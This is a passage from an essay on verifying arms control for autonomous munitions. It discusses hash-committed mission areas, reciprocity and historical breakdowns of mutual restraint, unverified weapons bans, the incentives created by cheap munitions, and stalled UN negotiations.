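Other states cannot know a weapon's search area unless the army using it declares it, and declaring it before launch would warn the enemy. The army could instead compute a hash of each mission's area and time, deposit the hash before launch, and reveal the details months later to be checked against the hash. It would have to add a long random number to the details before computing the hash, since the enemy could otherwise try every likely area and time until one matched. Wreckage far outside the recorded area would suggest a breach, unless jamming had pushed the munition off course.

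Inspectors would also need exact limits. The measures that the ICRC's delegate defended in the United Nations transcript set no maximum area or duration, so an inspector couldn't establish that a weapon's search had broken them.

Limits that another state can observe would do little for the people in the farming district. A ban on use in cities wouldn't apply there, and a munition could stay inside its square, attack only vehicles and still destroy a tractor every hour. These limits are a good basis for a treaty between rivals, but they can't adequately replace testing the munition.

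### Keeping a rule that rivals might break

No outside authority can force states to honour an arms control agreement. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that states generally rely on reciprocity, which is harder to sustain when they can't easily verify what others do.

Mistakes can also end mutual restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and in September Germany began its sustained bombing of London. People could see where the bombs had fallen but not what the crews had intended. Under a performance standard, similar incidents would happen regularly, because certified munitions would sometimes hit civilian buses. For restraint to last, the other side would have to believe that these were errors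 the standard permitted.

States keep some rules that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body. Neither weapon is likely to decide a war, so a state loses little by complying even if its rival cheats. Biological weapons may have seemed more valuable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the treaty banning them has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but inspectors have never conducted one.

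An army has some reason to keep its munitions accurate whatever its enemy does, because a munition that hits a tractor instead of a tank is wasted. That reason is weak when munitions are cheap. Suppose a munition costs $50,000 and destroying a tank is worth $3 million to the army. If the army considers only its own costs and gains, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a vehicle is a tank exceeds 1 in 60, or about 1.7%, unless the munition is likely to find a better target. If the army instead treats attacking a civilian vehicle as 10 times as bad as sparing a tank, attacking is justified only when that chance exceeds 91%.

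Requiring approval can put an army at an even greater disadvantage if the enemy jams communications heavily. A compliant army's munitions would circle until they ran out of fuel, while a cheating rival's would keep attacking. Fear of being the only side to comply therefore probably threatens this rule more than it threatens a moderate performance standard.

The law limits reciprocity. An enemy's violations don't release an army from the duty of distinction, and Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians. A government that considers a strict cut-off necessary for distinction therefore has to keep it even if its rival cheats, but a government that accepts the cut-off as an extra restraint for mutual benefit will want to be able to drop it in that case.

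States make a political decision about how much checking is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists did not choose either number. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required intrusive inspections.

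States are far from discussing such numbers for autonomous weapons. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed the proposed approach to binding rules at the November review conference, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. Anews reported that procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention.

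A voluntary start seems more realistic. Altmann suggests that, before any treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. An army whose operators had made the decisions could use this confirmation to answer an accusation that its munitions were choosing their own targets.
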